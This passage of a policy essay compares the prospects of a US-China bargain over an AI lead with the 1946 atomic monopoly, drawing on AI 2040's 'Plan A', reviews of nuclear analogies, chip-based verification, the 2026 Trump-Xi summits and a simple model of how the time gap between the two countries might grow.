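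In "Plan A," a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in different countries catch up with the leaders. Governments can then see what everyone is doing and enforce limits. They also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each can destroy the others' computing power. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. It says the winner of an uncontrolled race would probably have only a small lead and be unwilling to slow down.

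Plan A resembles the openness Bohr wanted in 1944, and it would answer the main Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan, that the United States would keep its advantage until the last stage. But it would shift the risk to the United States, which could not take back the research it had published if the deal collapsed.

### What comparisons with the bomb are good for

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts at nuclear control, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She found that many do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and the bomb. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help describe a rivalry even when the technology differs. Others use nuclear history as a warning, or to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously.

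According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Hatz also finds widespread doubt about creating an AI version of the IAEA, although researchers often propose it. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and AI changes faster and is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is misdirecting policy, and wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers. The comparison has become very common in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

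She does find it helpful to compare an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a dangerous model. But nuclear weapons do damage when a government uses them, while a released model can do harm later, through the many people who use it. A country can't keep a monopoly on AI if its companies sell it to the public.

### How AI differs from the bomb

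Private companies own most advanced AI, so a president who wanted to trade away part of the lead would first have to make them cooperate. This weakens the government's bargaining position, but it still has some leverage because it controls the export of American chips.

Leaks also do more damage than they did in the 1940s. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing designs, whereas a stolen, finished AI model works as soon as it is on suitable chips. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key research ideas in an hour's phone call. Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. Toby Ord, who wrote the study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz reviews, concludes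 that even security as strict as at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind.

AI's everyday usefulness can help or hurt the leading country. Few countries had any use for a bomb in 1946, but nearly all of them want AI for their businesses and hospitals. The United States can therefore attach conditions to what it sells, as it did with reactors in the 1950s, starting with products that already exist. But every country, including the United States, would give up more by limiting AI than it would have by banning bombs. Negotiators would also have to separate dangerous AI from a huge number of ordinary uses, which is a harder version of the problem the consultants faced with nuclear power.

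Inspectors would find it very hard to check software, which anyone can copy and hide. Chips are more promising because a few companies make the most advanced ones, training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and large data centers use enormous amounts of electricity. A study by Baker in Hatz's review argues that AI verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments develop the methods early and focus on hardware. Either government could probably find the other's largest data centers with satellites, which the Americans didn't have in 1946.

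But finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, and they admit that verification might leak sensitive information. It could also show a rival what to sabotage. The transparency-security trade-off would therefore remain, though it would probably be less severe than for Stalin.

Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that there is no level at which a further advantage in AI stops mattering. If so, a lead would be more valuable and harder to give up, and the mutual vulnerability that some researchers credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty might never develop. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be.

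China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946, so for now an American lead in AI is a weaker threat than the atomic monopoly was. It can't threaten China's survival in the way the monopoly threatened Moscow unless AI can defeat those weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that it will. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could stop even superintelligence from doing so.

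Finally, AI has had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. The AI break-ins of 2026 frightened many people, but governments still disagree about how dangerous the technology is, which makes a treaty harder to reach. The lack of such an event also has an advantage, because the bombing set off Stalin's crash program to build an atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

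An American breakthrough could persuade China to race. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes this as evidence of how valuable the American lead is, but it could equally be an early sign that the lead is pushing China to race.

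### The five conditions applied to AI

The first condition is a lead that is large enough and lasts long enough. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available models, which are American. The true gap could be larger, because American companies have stronger unreleased models, or smaller, because Chinese companies may be holding models back too. But even a gap several times as long would leave little time for diplomacy, since the United States needed eleven months after its first atomic test just to present a plan.

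The American lead in chips is longer and more useful in bargaining. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have called the shortage of chips a main obstacle. The United States can offer these companies something they want immediately, which Baruch could not offer Stalin.

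China can use any chips it receives as a reward to catch up, but if the United States refuses to sell chips whatever China does, it has no reward to offer. The United States might avoid this problem by renting China computing power that inspectors could monitor and the United States could cut off. But China would then depend on a rival, which would give it good reason to keep developing its own chips.

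The United States has shown little sign of wanting to trade away any of its lead. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but it wants tighter export controls first and argues that talks go best when the American advantage is large. It also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner would wait until victory was certain. Like the American officials of 1946, both would postpone the main concession until the other side had little choice.

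China would agree only if it preferred the rules to catching up. As the Soviet case showed, refusing a deal becomes more attractive as the time needed to catch up gets shorter, and three months is very short. Rules that kept China permanently in second place would have little appeal. But China might accept rules that stopped both countries, especially if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI themselves.

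The people who build AI have more say than the atomic scientists did, but they can't sign a treaty. An American president would have to want one, and the Senate would have to approve it. Any plan based on denying chips to outsiders through export controls would also need allied governments to cooperate, because the companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines include TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands.

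Under either kind of plan, governments could probably verify where most of the chips were and roughly how much training they were doing, but they would be much less able to verify that nobody was working on better algorithms. An agreement to limit the largest training runs for a few years therefore looks more feasible than one to prevent superintelligence forever.

### What governments did in 2026

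Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits that autumn. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Axios reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the subject.

They met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set basic safety limits. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice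 of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Both sides would have to follow the rule on military decisions, but neither would have to give up any chips or models. Compliance would be very hard to verify. The Soviet Union agreed just as readily in December 1945 to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the difficult negotiations came later. A channel for discussing accidents could still prevent a crisis, but countries have good reasons to want one whether or not one of them is ahead.

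China has made no visible concession on AI traceable to the American lead. If anything, China has been asking for rules that the United States has resisted. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its risks together and keep it under human control. In 1946 the United States at least proposed a detailed system of control. Xi gave up nothing by making his appeal, and it may have been partly for show, like some of Molotov's speeches. The United States could test whether he meant it by asking which Chinese data centers inspectors could visit.

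The United States also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions threatened the improvement in relations. Washington may be saving the chips for a later bargain, but it has not publicly named any safety rules that China could accept in exchange.

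Britain is trying to shape the rules without a lead in AI. In a November 30 speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. As chair, Britain can put these ideas on the agenda, but it has little leverage to persuade the United States or China to make significant sacrifices.

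### A lead that grows

The best reply to this pessimism is that an AI lead might grow, because AI can help to build better AI. The atomic lead was bound to shrink in the respect that mattered most, since the Soviet Union needed only one successful test to end the monopoly. Anthropic argues that the country with the most computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its best models to develop the next ones. It believes that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling and distillation and closed other loopholes.

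AI can speed up research without lengthening a country's lead in time. Suppose American research doubles in speed when American models reach a certain level, and Chinese research does the same when Chinese models reach that level three months later. China stays three months behind, so diplomats get no extra time to negotiate. The difference in ability does grow, because three months now bring twice as much progress, and this could make the lead more frightening.

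The gap in time grows only if China needs longer than the United States to make the same progress. If China is now L months behind and needs k times as long, then by the time the United States has advanced for another t months, China will be

L + (k − 1) × t

months behind. The table starts from a gap of three months, and the values of k are invented.

| Time China needs for the same progress (k) | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months |
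|---|---|---|
| The same as the United States (1) | 3 months | 3 months |
| A quarter longer (1.25) | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half as long again (1.5) | 9 months | 15 months |
| Twice as long (2) | 15 months | 27 months |

Reaching Anthropic's target by the end of 2028 would require k to be between about 1.4 and 1.9. That is possible, since Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. But leaks lower k toward 1, and Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which are much easier to steal than chips. Raschka's figure for December also doesn't show that the gap has started to widen, since Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May.

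A two-year US lead would leave time to negotiate and make refusing a deal less attractive to China. But it would also give China a stronger reason to sabotage American data centers, and it would make the United States less willing to bargain, since a president whose lead was growing every month would have even less reason than Truman had to give any of it up.
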